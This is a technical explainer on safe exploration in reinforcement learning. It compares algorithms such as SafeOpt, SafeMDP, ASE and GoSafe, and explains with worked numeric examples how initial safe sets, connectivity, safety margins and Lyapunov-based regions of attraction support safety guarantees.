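An agent that knows the dynamics can work out its own routes between states in the initial safe set $S_0$, but if the dynamics are unknown, someone may have to supply these routes. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) assume that the designers provide a list of known moves connecting any two states in $S_0$. Their formal assumption lets the routes pass outside $S_0$, which is harmless because every state on a route has known moves that lead back in. They acknowledge that this requirement may be too strict for some applications. They say it is then enough for each state in $S_0$ to have a safe action, even if its exact result is uncertain, though exploration may be less efficient.

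Prajapat and colleagues require *controllability*. For every plausible model and any two states in the safe set, there must be controls that take the system from one state to the other within a fixed number of steps, $\Delta H$. They need this because the agent may finish one run in one part of the safe set when the best plan for the next run starts in another. The controls can differ between models, so the condition does not guarantee a single control sequence that works for all of them.

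### Being safe under every plausible model

If the dynamics are unknown, the set must be invariant under all the plausible models $\mathcal{F}$, and the same policy $\pi$ must work for all of them:

$$f(s, \pi(s)) \in S \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

The set $v^2 \le 8d$ passes this test for braking rates from 4 to 6 because full braking lowers $v^2$ by at least 8 per metre, whichever rate is true. The set $v^2 \le 10d$ fails because a car at 9.5 m/s would crash if its brakes were weak.

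There must be a single action that is safe under every model. The foggy ridge failed this condition because the safe direction in each world was unsafe in the other.

Bıyık and colleagues define safety in terms of what the agent knows. A state is safe relative to $S_0$ and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of known transitions if the agent can use $\mathcal{T}$ to choose actions that are certain to bring it back to $S_0$. By this definition, the car at 9.5 m/s is unsafe until a brake test rules out weak brakes. There is no separate constraint to check, because an unsafe state is one from which the agent cannot recover. The definition therefore requires no safety measurements, but the algorithm treats everything in $S_0$ as a good place to return to.

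To apply the definition, they assume that the dynamics are deterministic and have known Lipschitz constants, $L_s$ for changes in the state and $L_a$ for changes in the action. If action $a'$ took the system from $s'$ to $s''$, then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to somewhere near $s''$. The possible outcomes are those that agree with every known transition:

$$f_u(s,a) = \bigcap_{(s',a',s'') \in \mathcal{T}} \{x : d(x,s'') \le L_s\, d(s,s') + L_a\, d(a,a')\}$$

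If all these outcomes lie in the current safe set, the algorithm adds $s$ to it.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the centre. Beyond that, mud shortens the jumps more and more, and from 9 units out the robot cannot move. The initial safe set is the firm ground, and $L_s$ is 3. Suppose the robot has observed that a jump of 3 units to the left takes it from position 3 to position 0. From position 4, which is 1 unit from position 3, the same jump must land within 3 units of 0, which is firm ground. Position 4 is therefore safe, even though the robot has never been there. The robot would actually land at 1.5 from position 4. From position 5, the jump could land up to 6 units from 0, so this observation alone does not show that position 5 is safe.

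Unlike the guarantees of the other three algorithms, this one has no probability of failure if the two constants are large enough. In the muddy simulation, a robot that chose its actions at random soon reached an unsafe state. In a second simulation, on hilly ground, none of the methods reached the edge of the largest possible safe set within 600 actions. One method, which always chose the action expected to enlarge the safe set most, got stuck near one edge and hardly explored the other side. It could have gone back safely, but returnability does not ensure that an agent's exploration rule will take it back.

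Both simulations have only one dimension. The algorithm has to explore the boundary of the safe set without extrapolating from data, and the number of states on that boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the algorithm would be hard to use on a robot with many joints.

### A margin for experiments

An agent at the edge of its safe set may have only one safe action. At 10 metres and 8.9 m/s, the car in the example must brake fully at once. At 8 m/s, the designers can certify that it will stop within 8 metres. The remaining 2 metres give it a quarter of a second to take other actions before it must brake.

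*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) shows how an agent can use a *safety margin*. The dynamics are unknown, the cost function is known, and safety means the expected cost of each episode is at most $\tau$ (here a cost limit, not the minimum probability in ASE). The agent knows a baseline policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost is at most $\tau - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the margin.

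To explore, the agent follows $\pi^0$ except at $t$ chosen steps of the episode, where it acts at random with probability $\epsilon_0$. The total cost of an episode is never more than 1, so the random actions raise the expected cost by at most $\epsilon_0 t$. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the margin is 0.05. If the agent acts at random with probability 0.02 at each of two steps, the expected cost rises by at most 0.04, leaving 0.01 of the margin to cover errors in the estimated dynamics. Once the estimates are good enough, the agent can try other policies that also leave enough margin for random actions.

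This method needs a margin to try any random actions. Huang and colleagues prove that, given a margin, the agent stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and needs as many episodes as the best algorithms without a safety limit, up to constant factors. However, this limit also applies only on average.

When safety must hold at every step, the margin is a distance. Prajapat and colleagues require the safe policy to bring the system at least $\epsilon$ inside the edge of the safe set, under every plausible model and every possible disturbance. The states and controls must also stay at least $\epsilon$ away from their limits. The margin is needed because the agent can learn the dynamics only to within some tolerance in finite time. Random disturbances limit how small $\epsilon$ can be, so a noisier system needs a larger margin.

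### Why very small sets can qualify and still be useless

A single state can be a valid initial safe set. In SafeMDP, the state only needs to satisfy the constraint and have an action that leads back to it. For example, a car parked with its handbrake on can stay where it is whatever its braking rate is, but staying parked provides no information about its brakes.

SafeMDP is guaranteed to find all the states that are safely reachable from the initial set, up to a chosen accuracy, but that set may be too small for a rover to leave its home square. Suppose the home square's safety value is 0.1 above the threshold, the neighbouring squares are a metre away, and the safety value can change by up to 0.2 per metre. A neighbour could then be 0.1 below the threshold, so even a perfect measurement at home cannot show that it is safe. The safely reachable region is the home square alone, and the guarantee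 holds even though the rover never moves. If home were 0.3 above the threshold, a precise enough measurement could certify the neighbours, and the rover could start exploring those from which it can return.

How useful a small set is also depends on what the agent may do outside it. Prajapat and colleagues let the agent leave the safe set as long as it can return safely under every plausible model. They do not allow a set with only one state, because it would have no room for the margin $\epsilon$, but a small set of near-standstill states could qualify. If the designers know that the braking rate is at least 4, a car at 10 metres can speed up to 5 m/s and then brake, since it needs at most about 3 metres to stop. Measuring the braking would show that the true rate is 5, so 9.5 m/s could then be certified as safe. Without a known lower limit on the braking rate, the car would have to stay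 where it was.

### Which guarantee needs which condition

All four algorithms in the next table promise safety at every step, but they start from different assumptions.

| | SafeMDP | ASE | Bıyık and colleagues | Prajapat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Safety function | Random dynamics | Deterministic dynamics | Dynamics, with bounded noise |
| Designers supply | Safe states | Safe state-action pairs | Safe states and known moves between them | Safe states and a policy that stays among them |
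| Constraint | $r(s) \ge h$ | No negative rewards | Ability to return to $S_0$ | Known limits on states and controls |
| Movement within the set | Between any two states, without leaving | Between any two states, with probability one | Between any two states, by known moves | Between any two states within $\Delta H$ steps, for each plausible model |
| Safety holds | With probability $1-\delta$ | With probability $1-\delta$ | With certainty | With probability $1-\delta$ |

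An agent needs fewer conditions to stay safe than to explore or earn a high reward. In the next table, "full exploration" means finding everything the agent can safely reach from its starting set, and "near-optimal reward" means doing almost as well as the best policy within that reachable set.

| Condition on the initial safe set | Safety at every step | Full exploration | Near-optimal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
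| Contains the starting state | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Every state meets the constraint | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Closed or control invariant | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Holds for all plausible models | Needed if the dynamics are unknown | Needed if the dynamics are unknown | Needed if the dynamics are unknown |
| Agent can move within it and return | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Leaves a safety margin | Not needed | Needed to get beyond the starting set | Needed by Prajapat and colleagues, not by ASE |
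| Allows informative data | Not needed | Needed to get beyond the starting set | Needed |

The last condition varies by method. ASE can add a new action only if it has learned, from similar actions inside the current set, how to return to the set afterwards. To guarantee a near-optimal reward, Roderick and colleagues assume that the set always contains such actions, so the agent can learn what it needs without leaving.

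ASE suits an initial safe set in which the agent can run many useful experiments. Prajapat and colleagues assume almost the opposite. Their guarantee of near-optimal reward requires the agent to already know the dynamics inside the set to within a small tolerance, so it has to collect informative data outside the set and be sure of getting back.

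## Why are safe states assumed to be connected, and what if they are not?

Most theorems about safe exploration assume that the initial safe set is connected, not that all safe states are. Their guarantees cover only the states that the agent can reach from that set through a chain of certified steps. A safe region separated from the initial set by unsafe states is not covered, even if it contains the best state.

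The restriction has two causes. An agent usually judges whether a new state is safe from data collected nearby, and it has no data from beyond the unsafe states. It also has to reach the new state without taking an unsafe step.

### How SafeOpt grows its safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, searches for the best settings of a system, such as a drone's controller settings, when the safety function is unknown. It has to work with incomplete data, but after each trial it can switch to any other setting without passing through the ones in between.

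Let $g(a)$ be the safety value of setting $a$, which must not fall below zero, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g$. If the algorithm knows $g$ to within $\epsilon$ at every setting in a safe set $S$, it can extend the set to

$$S \cup \{a : g(a') - \epsilon - L\,d(a,a') \ge 0 \text{ for some } a' \in S\}$$

Repeating this until there is nothing left to add gives SafeOpt's reachable set. With high probability, SafeOpt finds the best setting in this set, up to the accuracy $\epsilon$. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that SafeOpt cannot detect a safe region separate from the one it starts in, so it may miss the best setting overall.

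The rule cannot use a certified setting $a'$ to certify a new setting $a$ if an unsafe setting $u$ lies on the straight line between them. Since $g(u)$ is below zero, $g(a')$ must be less than $L\,d(a',u)$. The new setting is further from $a'$ than $u$ is, so $g(a') - L\,d(a,a')$ is negative and the rule rejects it. More accurate measurements would not help, because the argument still holds when $\epsilon$ is zero.

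Separate safe regions occur even in simple control problems. Take a machine with one adjustable feedback gain, $k$, whose motion depends on the roots of

$$s^3 + ks^2 + ks + (5k - 5)$$

A disturbance dies away if every root has a negative real part. For a cubic $s^3 + As^2 + Bs + C$, this happens exactly when $A$ and $C$ are positive and $AB$ is greater than $C$. Here, $k$ must lie between 1 and about 1.38, or above about 3.62. Values from about 1.38 to 3.62 leave the machine oscillating or make the oscillation grow.

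An engineer who knows only that $k = 1.2$ is safe can use SafeOpt to search the lower region. With the best gain there, disturbances decay at about 0.35 per second. At $k = 50$ the rate would be 0.46, but SafeOpt cannot reach that gain from $k = 1.2$.

### SafeMDP's three conditions

A rover cannot choose its next square as freely as SafeOpt chooses its next setting. SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, therefore adds two conditions on movement to SafeOpt's rule. The dynamics $f$ are known, the safety function $r$ is unknown, and safety must hold at every step.

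Suppose the rover knows $r$ to within $\epsilon$ throughout a safe set $S$. It may add a state only if the state meets all three conditions:

1. The rover can classify it as safe from a distance. The states that pass are $R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{s : r(s') - \epsilon - L\,d(s,s') > h \text{ for some } s' \in S\}$.
2. The rover can reach it from $S$ in one move. These states are $R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = f(s',a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a\}$.
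3. The rover can get back to $S$ using only states that it can classify as safe. This is the returnability operator of the previous section, $\overline{R}^{\text{ret}}(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S), S)$.

One round of expansion keeps the states that all three sets have in common:

$$R_\epsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \overline{R}^{\text{ret}}(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S), S)$$

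The rover measures the new states before the next round. Repeating the operator from $S_0$ until the set stops growing gives $\overline{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, the largest set that any algorithm with this information could certify without visiting an unsafe state.

In this example, the rover starts in cell 1 of a row of six cells, spaced one unit apart, and can move left or right. The Lipschitz constant is 1, the threshold is 0, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

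| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round in which the rover certifies it | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | Never | Never |

In the first round, cell 1 guarantees a value of at least $2 - 0.1 - 1 = 0.9$ in cell 2, but its bound for cell 3, which is two units away, is too low to certify that cell. Cell 2 then certifies cell 3, and cell 3 certifies cell 4 with a lower bound of $1.5 - 0.1 - 1 = 0.4$. The bound from cell 4 to cell 5 is $0.5 - 0.1 - 1 = -0.6$, so expansion stops. Cell 6 is a safe island because it satisfies the constraint but can only be reached through cell 5, which does not.

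The rover can also get stuck when all the ground is safe. If cell 5 had a value of 0.3, all six cells would satisfy the constraint, but the rover would still stop at cell 4 because the sum there would be the same. Shorter moves would solve this if the value changed steadily between cells and the rover could stop and measure at every tenth of a unit. Each position would then have a value of at least 0.3, which leaves at least 0.1 after subtracting the tolerance and the distance, so the rover could certify its way to cell 6. Whether a region counts as connected can therefore depend on the grid spacing as well as the terrain.

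The third condition matters when moves are irreversible. Suppose the step from cell 3 to cell 4 is a ledge that the rover can drive down but not up. The rover can still classify cell 4 as safe and reach it, but it cannot return, so the safe set ends at cell 3. If a separate track led from cell 4 back to cell 1, and the rover could already classify every part of that track as safe, it could add cell 4, because the return route can differ from the outward route.

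### The rover and the crater

The Martian terrain in SafeMDP's test had a crater of this kind. The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner of the map and the crater in another. The squares were one metre wide and the slope limit was 25 degrees, so climbing more than 47 centimetres to the next square broke the constraint, but driving down the same slope did not. The rover could therefore enter the crater without breaking the constraint and have no safe way out.

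As the first section described, SafeMDP covered over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area, while versions without a return condition or a slope limit failed. A third version kept both conditions but always measured the most uncertain safe move, even when the result could not enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same 525 rounds. A rover that moved at random eventually attempted an unsafe move.

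SafeMDP left some safe moves near the crater untried because its model had too little data to classify them as safe. The experiment also used a simplified classification step, in which SafeMDP classified moves directly from the Gaussian process, which predicted heights from earlier measurements, and used the Lipschitz constant only to choose where to measure next. The experiment is therefore a better test of the movement conditions than of the distance rule in the six-cell example.

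### Which promises depend on connectivity

SafeMDP's theorem guarantees both safety and full exploration. Full exploration means that, with high probability, after finitely many measurements the rover's safe set contains all of $\overline{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\overline{R}_0(S_0)$, the set the rover could reach with perfect measurements. In the six-cell example, both sets consist of cells 1 to 4, so exploration is complete by this definition once the rover has found those four cells, although cell 6 is also safe.

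The theorem also requires a safe route between any two initial states, because SafeMDP chooses a place to measure before it plans a route there. A rover with no such route could choose a target in its own part of the set, or stay where it was if it had a safe action that kept it there. It would remain safe but explore less.

The two guarantees are easier to separate in ASE, Roderick and colleagues' algorithm for unknown, random dynamics. Its guarantee of safety at every step depends on a closed set of actions without negative rewards. Within such a set, the agent always has another permitted action, even if it cannot travel between distant parts of the set.

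ASE's guarantee about reward does depend on the agent being able to move between states. It limits the number of steps at which the agent does more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best safe policy. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the initial set and the whole set of actions from which a safe return is possible are each communicating.

In an appendix they explain why they insist on returnability by distinguishing two kinds of island. A "True Safe Island" has no safe way out. An agent that enters one is stuck, but from then on the best safe policy would be stuck there too, so the agent can still do as well as the standard requires. A "False Safe Island" has a safe way out that the agent has not been able to certify. Suppose a rover drives down a ledge to a small plateau, and a gentle ramp behind a rock leads back up. The best policy would take the ramp and collect more reward elsewhere.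 The rover cannot certify the ramp unless the plateau has similar ground to practise on, so it may stay on the plateau forever, safe but falling short of the best policy at every step.

ASE therefore certifies the way back before it adds an action to its safe set. This also excludes true islands, which might offer a high reward. To include them, the agent would have to show that every possible way out of each island was unsafe, which Roderick and colleagues judged impractical for many problems.

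### The path-connected policy set

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between safety and reward, but for policies instead of states. The dynamics are unknown, and the expected cost of every episode must not exceed a limit $d$. Their algorithm samples many possible dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under all of them. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the gap between the real dynamics and the nearest sample. The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, any policy the algorithm accepts meets the limit on the real system, regardless of where the policy lies or what surrounds it.

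The theorem about reward shows that the final policy's reward is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best policy in a *path-connected* set. A policy belongs to this set if a continuous path connects it to a policy known in advance to be safe, and every policy along the path has a true expected cost of at most $d - \xi$, where $\xi$ is an extra margin larger than $\epsilon + \Delta_\zeta$.

The path is needed because of how the algorithm stops. It stops when no accepted policy would provide much more information. At that point, the sampled models misjudge the cost of every accepted policy by at most $\epsilon$. They could still be badly wrong about a rejected policy, and the best policy might be among those. The path rules this out by contradiction:

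1. Suppose the algorithm rejects some policy in the path-connected set. The other end of its path is a policy that the algorithm accepts. Somewhere between them there must be an accepted policy and a rejected one that are as close together as we like.
2. The models' uncertainty changes continuously from one policy to the next. Their error for the rejected neighbour can therefore be only slightly more than $\epsilon$.
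3. The rejected neighbour lies on the path, so its true cost is at most $d - \xi$. Every sampled model must then give it a cost of at most $d - \xi + \epsilon$, plus a small amount that shrinks as the two policies get closer.
4. Since $\xi$ is larger than $\epsilon + \Delta_\zeta$, this cost is below $d - \Delta_\zeta$ once the policies are close enough. The algorithm should have accepted the neighbour, which contradicts the first step.

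For example, let the cost limit be 10, with $\xi = 2$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\Delta_\zeta = 0.5$. Every policy on the path has a true cost of at most 8. Just across the supposed boundary, the models can overestimate this cost by barely more than 1, so their estimates are at most about 9. The algorithm accepts any estimate up to 9.5, so it would accept these policies too, and the boundary cannot exist.

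If a policy lies in a separate region, the argument does not apply to it, because no chain of safe policies links it to an accepted one. The algorithm may still accept the policy, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The algorithm searches all policies at once and does not have to follow a path, and data from one region may make the models accurate in another. Vignola and colleagues note that a smaller $\xi$ can join regions that would otherwise be separate, since it allows paths through policies closer to the limit.

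A limit on average cost allows another way to cross between disconnected safe regions, which a limit at every step would forbid. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1, a known policy costs 0.05, and no episode can cost more than 1. Before each episode, the agent could choose at random, trying an unknown policy with probability 0.05 and otherwise using the known one. The expected cost would be at most $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0975$, which is within the limit whichever unknown policy it tries. But one episode in twenty could end in a crash. Vignola and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which rules out this kind of mixture.

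### Connected ground and separate policies

The set of safe states can be connected even when the set of safe policies is not. Suppose a car drives at a fixed speed towards a stack of tyres, and its policy has a single setting, the steering angle. The car can pass on the left or on the right, but at any angle in between it hits the tyres. The safe steering angles therefore form two separate regions, even though the ground around the tyres is connected and a car could drive from one side to the other.

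Safe states can also be disconnected without affecting the set of safe policies. In the row of six cells, the safe states form two regions, cells 1 to 4 and cell 6. Every safe policy that starts in cell 1 stays in cells 1 to 4, so including cell 6 among the safe states doesn't change which policies are safe.

A gap between safe policies may exist only because the designers gave the policy too few adjustable settings. If the car's policy also controls its speed, the two safe regions connect. The designers can start with a policy that passes on the left, reduce the speed until the car stays parked, turn the wheel to the right, and then raise the speed again. Every policy along this path is safe, but the parked ones earn no reward. An agent searching for the best policy may therefore need to consider some very poor ones.

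### GoSafe: trying unknown policies with a backup ready

GoSafe, the method of Baumann and colleagues, crosses gaps between safe policies by monitoring each trial and replacing a controller that starts to fail. On a robot, danger usually takes time to develop, so GoSafe can step in before the controller does damage. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, in which it picks a setting and then learns whether that setting was safe.

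Both the dynamics and the safety values are unknown, and the constraint must hold at every moment. The designers provide at least one safe controller setting for the normal starting state $x_0$. GoSafe then learns pairs $(a, x)$ for which the robot can safely start using controller setting $a$ in state $x$. Each pair also serves as a backup, because switching to $a$ will keep the robot safe if it reaches $x$ during another trial.

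The algorithm works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the current safe region of settings.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn where each backup works. This can also reveal that two regions of settings are connected after all, just as adding speed control did for the car.
3. It tries settings from anywhere, without knowing whether they are safe, but starts only from states that have a backup. If the robot comes to the edge of the states with known backups, the algorithm switches to one of them and ends the trial. If the trial finishes without a switch, its setting is safe and may open up a new region, which the first two stages then explore.

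A trial may end early because the set of states with backups was too small rather than because the setting was bad, so GoSafe reconsiders such trials when the set grows. The second stage comes before the third because, with few backups, the algorithm would have to interrupt many more trials.

In the feedback example, GoSafe could try $k = 50$ even though it has only certified gains near 1.2. If the machine began to swing too far, the algorithm would switch back to 1.2 while that gain could still bring the machine to rest. SafeOpt could not take the same risk, because it cannot change the gain during a trial.

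GoSafe's guarantee needs more assumptions than SafeOpt's. The algorithm must be able to observe the state continuously, switch controllers immediately, and start the robot from different states. The same setting and starting state must always produce the same motion, which excludes random disturbances. Under these and the usual smoothness assumptions, GoSafe satisfies the constraints throughout learning with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also finds the best setting overall, to within $\epsilon$, if that setting's motion never touches the edge of the largest set of states for which GoSafe can learn backups. If the motion begins with a wide swing outside that set, GoSafe will interrupt it every time and never learn how good the setting is.

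Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm. The algorithm learned two settings, one for responding to the pole's angle and one for responding to the arm's angle. Both angles had to stay less than 90 degrees from their central positions. The first stage took 20 trials and found the best controller that SafeOpt could have found. After 100 trials of the second stage, the algorithm began to search globally. Most of these global trials ended early with a switch to a backup, but one eventually revealed a second safe region. The best controller there was slightly better than the best in the first region, and the pole never fell in any run.

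A comparison method that discouraged unsafe trials without forbidding them found a similar controller after only 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed well over a hundred trials, and it improved only a little on SafeOpt. The second region could be worth much more on another system, but nobody can know that before finding it.

The test did not meet all the conditions of the theorems. The algorithm received measurements 50 times a second instead of continuously, so it switched to a backup early to allow for movement between readings. Baumann and colleagues also set the width of the confidence intervals by hand and cut the second stage short. GoSafeOpt, a later extension by some of the same researchers, avoids the separate search over starting states. It stores the states that the robot passes through in safe trials and reuses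 the controllers from those trials as backups, which makes the approach practical for systems with more state variables.

GoSafe crosses gaps between safe controller settings, but the robot never leaves the states from which it can recover. In the six-cell example, a backup policy could stop the rover in cell 4 but could not get it safely past cell 5.

### Evidence from a related task

An agent can also use data from another task in which the second region has already been explored. Suppose the engineers have an older copy of the machine with the adjustable gain and know that the safety values of the two copies never differ by more than $c$ at the same gain. Then any gain whose safety value on the old machine is at least $c$, after allowing for measurement error, is safe on the new one.

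Let the safety value be the rate at which disturbances die away. At $k = 10$ the old machine has a rate of about 0.28. With a measurement error of at most 0.02 and $c = 0.1$, the new machine must have a rate of at least 0.16, so $k = 10$ is safe. SafeOpt can add this gain to its seed and explore the upper region from there, without trying any gain in between. If $c$ were 0.3, the old data would not be enough to certify this gain.

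The added assumption is the value of $c$, which is hard to check where it matters most. The engineers can compare the two machines at gains near 1.2, but agreement there does not prove agreement at 10. Somebody must also have explored the upper region on the old machine, perhaps on a test rig where a failure did little harm.

Transfer helps SafeOpt more than it helps a rover. A map from an earlier mission might prove that cell 6 is safe, but it would not make it any safer for the rover to cross cell 5 to reach it.

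### ASE's analogies

ASE transfers knowledge between different parts of the same environment. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The high rope may be far from anything the walker has tried, but a step on it has the same effect as a step on the practice rope.

The designers supply two functions that describe such similarities. An analogy function $\alpha$ matches each possible result of one action with the corresponding result of another. For example, it matches "one metre along the practice rope" with "one metre along the high rope". A distance $\Delta$ limits how much the probabilities of the matched results can differ:

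$$\sum_{s'} |T(s,a,s') - T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))| \le \Delta$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. If the agent has estimated the probabilities of the practice action's results to within some error, it knows those of the matching action to within that error plus $\Delta$. Once the total is at most half of $\tau$, the smallest probability that a possible result can have, the agent can tell which results are possible.

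To enlarge its safe set, ASE first collects every action outside the set that has known possible results and a reward that is not negative. It then removes any action that it cannot reach from the safe set, any from which it cannot return to the set, and any that might lead to a state without a permitted action. Removing one action can make another fail these checks, so the algorithm repeats them until nothing changes. It then adds the remaining actions to the safe set.

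ASE explores only some of what it safely can. It first plans a route to a high reward under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. If every action on the route is in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the first actions on the route that leave the safe set and identifies the return paths whose dynamics it would need to learn. The agent then tries similar actions inside the set. If there are no suitable ones, ASE marks the actions that leave the set as unsafe and plans a different route.

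To ensure that ASE never rejects a safe action in this way, Roderick and colleagues assume that, for every action on the way back from a new but safe action, the current safe set contains an action at most $\tau/4$ away. This assumption holds for a tightrope walker who has a practice rope, but not for one who has practised only on flat ground.

The agent also needs many practice repetitions under the error formula. In an environment with 100 states, with $\tau = 0.05$ and an allowed failure probability of 0.0001 for each estimate, it would have to repeat a single practice action about 250,000 times, even if the analogy were perfect. Roderick and colleagues say their theorem is not meant to give a tight count, and they used experiments to judge the algorithm's efficiency.

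One of these was the grid world with dangerous cells from the previous section, where the safe cells form five islands and the agent can jump from one to the next. Taking the same action in nearby cells counted as similar. The other was a platform game in which some jumps send the player over an edge with no way to recover. There, actions counted as similar if the player was on the same type of surface (sand, ice or concrete) and only the player's horizontal position differed.

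In the platform game, the three algorithms without a safety restriction reached 83, 542 and 768 dangerous states on average. ASE was as safe as the other algorithms restricted to the certified set, but made far fewer poor choices before settling on a good policy. In the platform game, it practised only on the side of the starting area relevant to its route, while one of the other restricted algorithms explored the whole area.

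The islands in the grid world are separate on the map, but jumps connect them. ASE adds a jump only after it has certified a way back. With a good analogy, ASE can certify a landing place far from any cell it has visited, which a rule based on distance alone could not do. It still cannot reach an island if no safe action leads there. The designers would have to place the agent on such an island themselves, and they would need a second initial safe set to do so safely.

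## How can an approximate model certify a safe set?

An approximate model can certify a safe set if the designers know how wrong the model might be. The usual method starts from an *equilibrium*, a state the system stays in unless disturbed, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The designers use the model to build a controller that returns the system to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. They then look for the largest region in which the controller is sure to work despite the model's errors.

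The main tool is a *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Its *level set* at $c$ contains every state with $v(x) \le c$. If the controller lowers $v$ at every step from every state in the level set except the equilibrium, the system can never leave, because every state outside has a higher value of $v$. If the dynamics are also continuous, the system settles at the equilibrium. Control engineers call such a set a *region of attraction*. It is control invariant, so it can serve as an initial safe set if it also lies inside the constraint set.

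The check has to cover a whole level set, because the system could leave a region of any other shape even while $v$ decreases, and $v$ might rise once the system is outside.

For a machine with moving parts, physical energy is often a good Lyapunov function. In reinforcement learning, a policy's total future cost can also work if every state except the equilibrium has a positive cost, because the remaining total then falls with each step. This can fail if later costs are discounted, so designers still have to check the function they choose.

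In all the methods below, the dynamics are partly unknown, the constraints are known, and safety must hold at every step.

### An example in one dimension

Let $x$ be a machine's distance from its equilibrium. Without control, this distance grows by half at each step. The model also has an unknown error $e(x)$ of at most $0.2x^2$ in either direction:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t + e(x_t)$$

The controller $u = -x$ changes this to $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e(x_t)$. If the model were perfect, the controller would halve the distance from any starting point. With the error, the next distance can be as large as $0.5|x| + 0.2x^2$, which is smaller than $|x|$ only when $|x|$ is below 2.5. From 2 the machine moves to 1.8 at worst, but from 3 it could move out to 3.3. Halving the error coefficient to 0.1 extends the limit from 2.5 to 5.

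The certified region also depends on how the error behaves near the equilibrium, where the bound $0.2x^2$ shrinks quickly. If the error could be larger by $0.3|x|$, the limit would fall from 2.5 to 1, and if it could be larger by $0.5|x|$, the designers could not certify any region.

With an additional constant error of 0.1, the distance is sure to shrink only when it is between about 0.22 and 2.28. The machine still can't leave the region within 2.28 of the equilibrium, so this region remains a valid initial safe set. But the designers can show only that the machine ends up within about 0.22 of the equilibrium, not that it settles at the equilibrium itself.

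### Measuring the model's error

Data from inside the certified region can make the region larger. Suppose the designers know that the error has the form $kx^2$, with $k$ between −0.2 and 0.2. They measure the error at $x = 1$ as zero, to within 0.1. Now $k$ must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the limit rises to 5, even though the machine has never gone beyond $x = 1$. This conclusion depends on the assumed form of the error.

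Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, make a weaker assumption. They model the unknown error as a Gaussian process and assume a bound $B_g$ on its complexity. The controller and the Lyapunov function $V$ are fixed. In continuous time, $V$ changes at the rate

$$\dot V(x) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,\big(f(x) + g(x)\big)$$

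where $f$ is the model and $g$ its error, both with the controller included. This rate is linear in $g$, so the Gaussian process for $g$ also gives a prediction and an uncertainty for $\dot V$. If the upper end of the confidence interval is negative throughout a level set, the set is a region of attraction with high probability. The algorithm searches for the largest such level set, measures the error at the most uncertain state in it, and repeats.

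The method needs an initial safe set in which $V$ decreases on the real system. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume this set instead of deriving it. They note that one exists if the controller stabilises the model near the equilibrium and the slope of the model error is zero at the equilibrium, as it is for $0.2x^2$.

In the 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues also let the algorithm change the controller. In each round it computes a new policy, finds the largest level set it can certify for that policy, and takes a measurement. If the new policy's level set is smaller than the old policy's, the algorithm can go back to the old policy.

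Exploratory actions only have to keep the system inside the level set in the worst case, even if they don't lower $v$. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the certified set is $|x| \le 2.4$. At $x = 1$ the controller would choose $u = -1$, but any action between −3.7 and 0.7 is safe for one step, because the controller can take over from whatever state the system reaches. The agent can therefore learn about actions that its current policy would never take.

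With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction. A second part of the theorem guarantees full exploration, but only for an idealised algorithm that solves an intractable optimisation problem in each round, not for the practical version.

### Checking a continuous region on a grid

A level set contains infinitely many states, and a computer can check only some of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues place a grid over the region so that every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. They then require $v$ to fall by more than a minimum amount at each grid point:

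$$u_n(x, \pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v$$

Here $u_n$ is the upper confidence bound on the value of $v$ after the next step, and $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. The present value of $v$ can differ by up to $L_v\tau$ between a grid point and a state at distance $\tau$. The next value can differ by up to $L_v L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$, because both the state and the policy's action may differ. If $v$ falls at the grid point by more than the sum of these differences, it must also fall at the nearby state.

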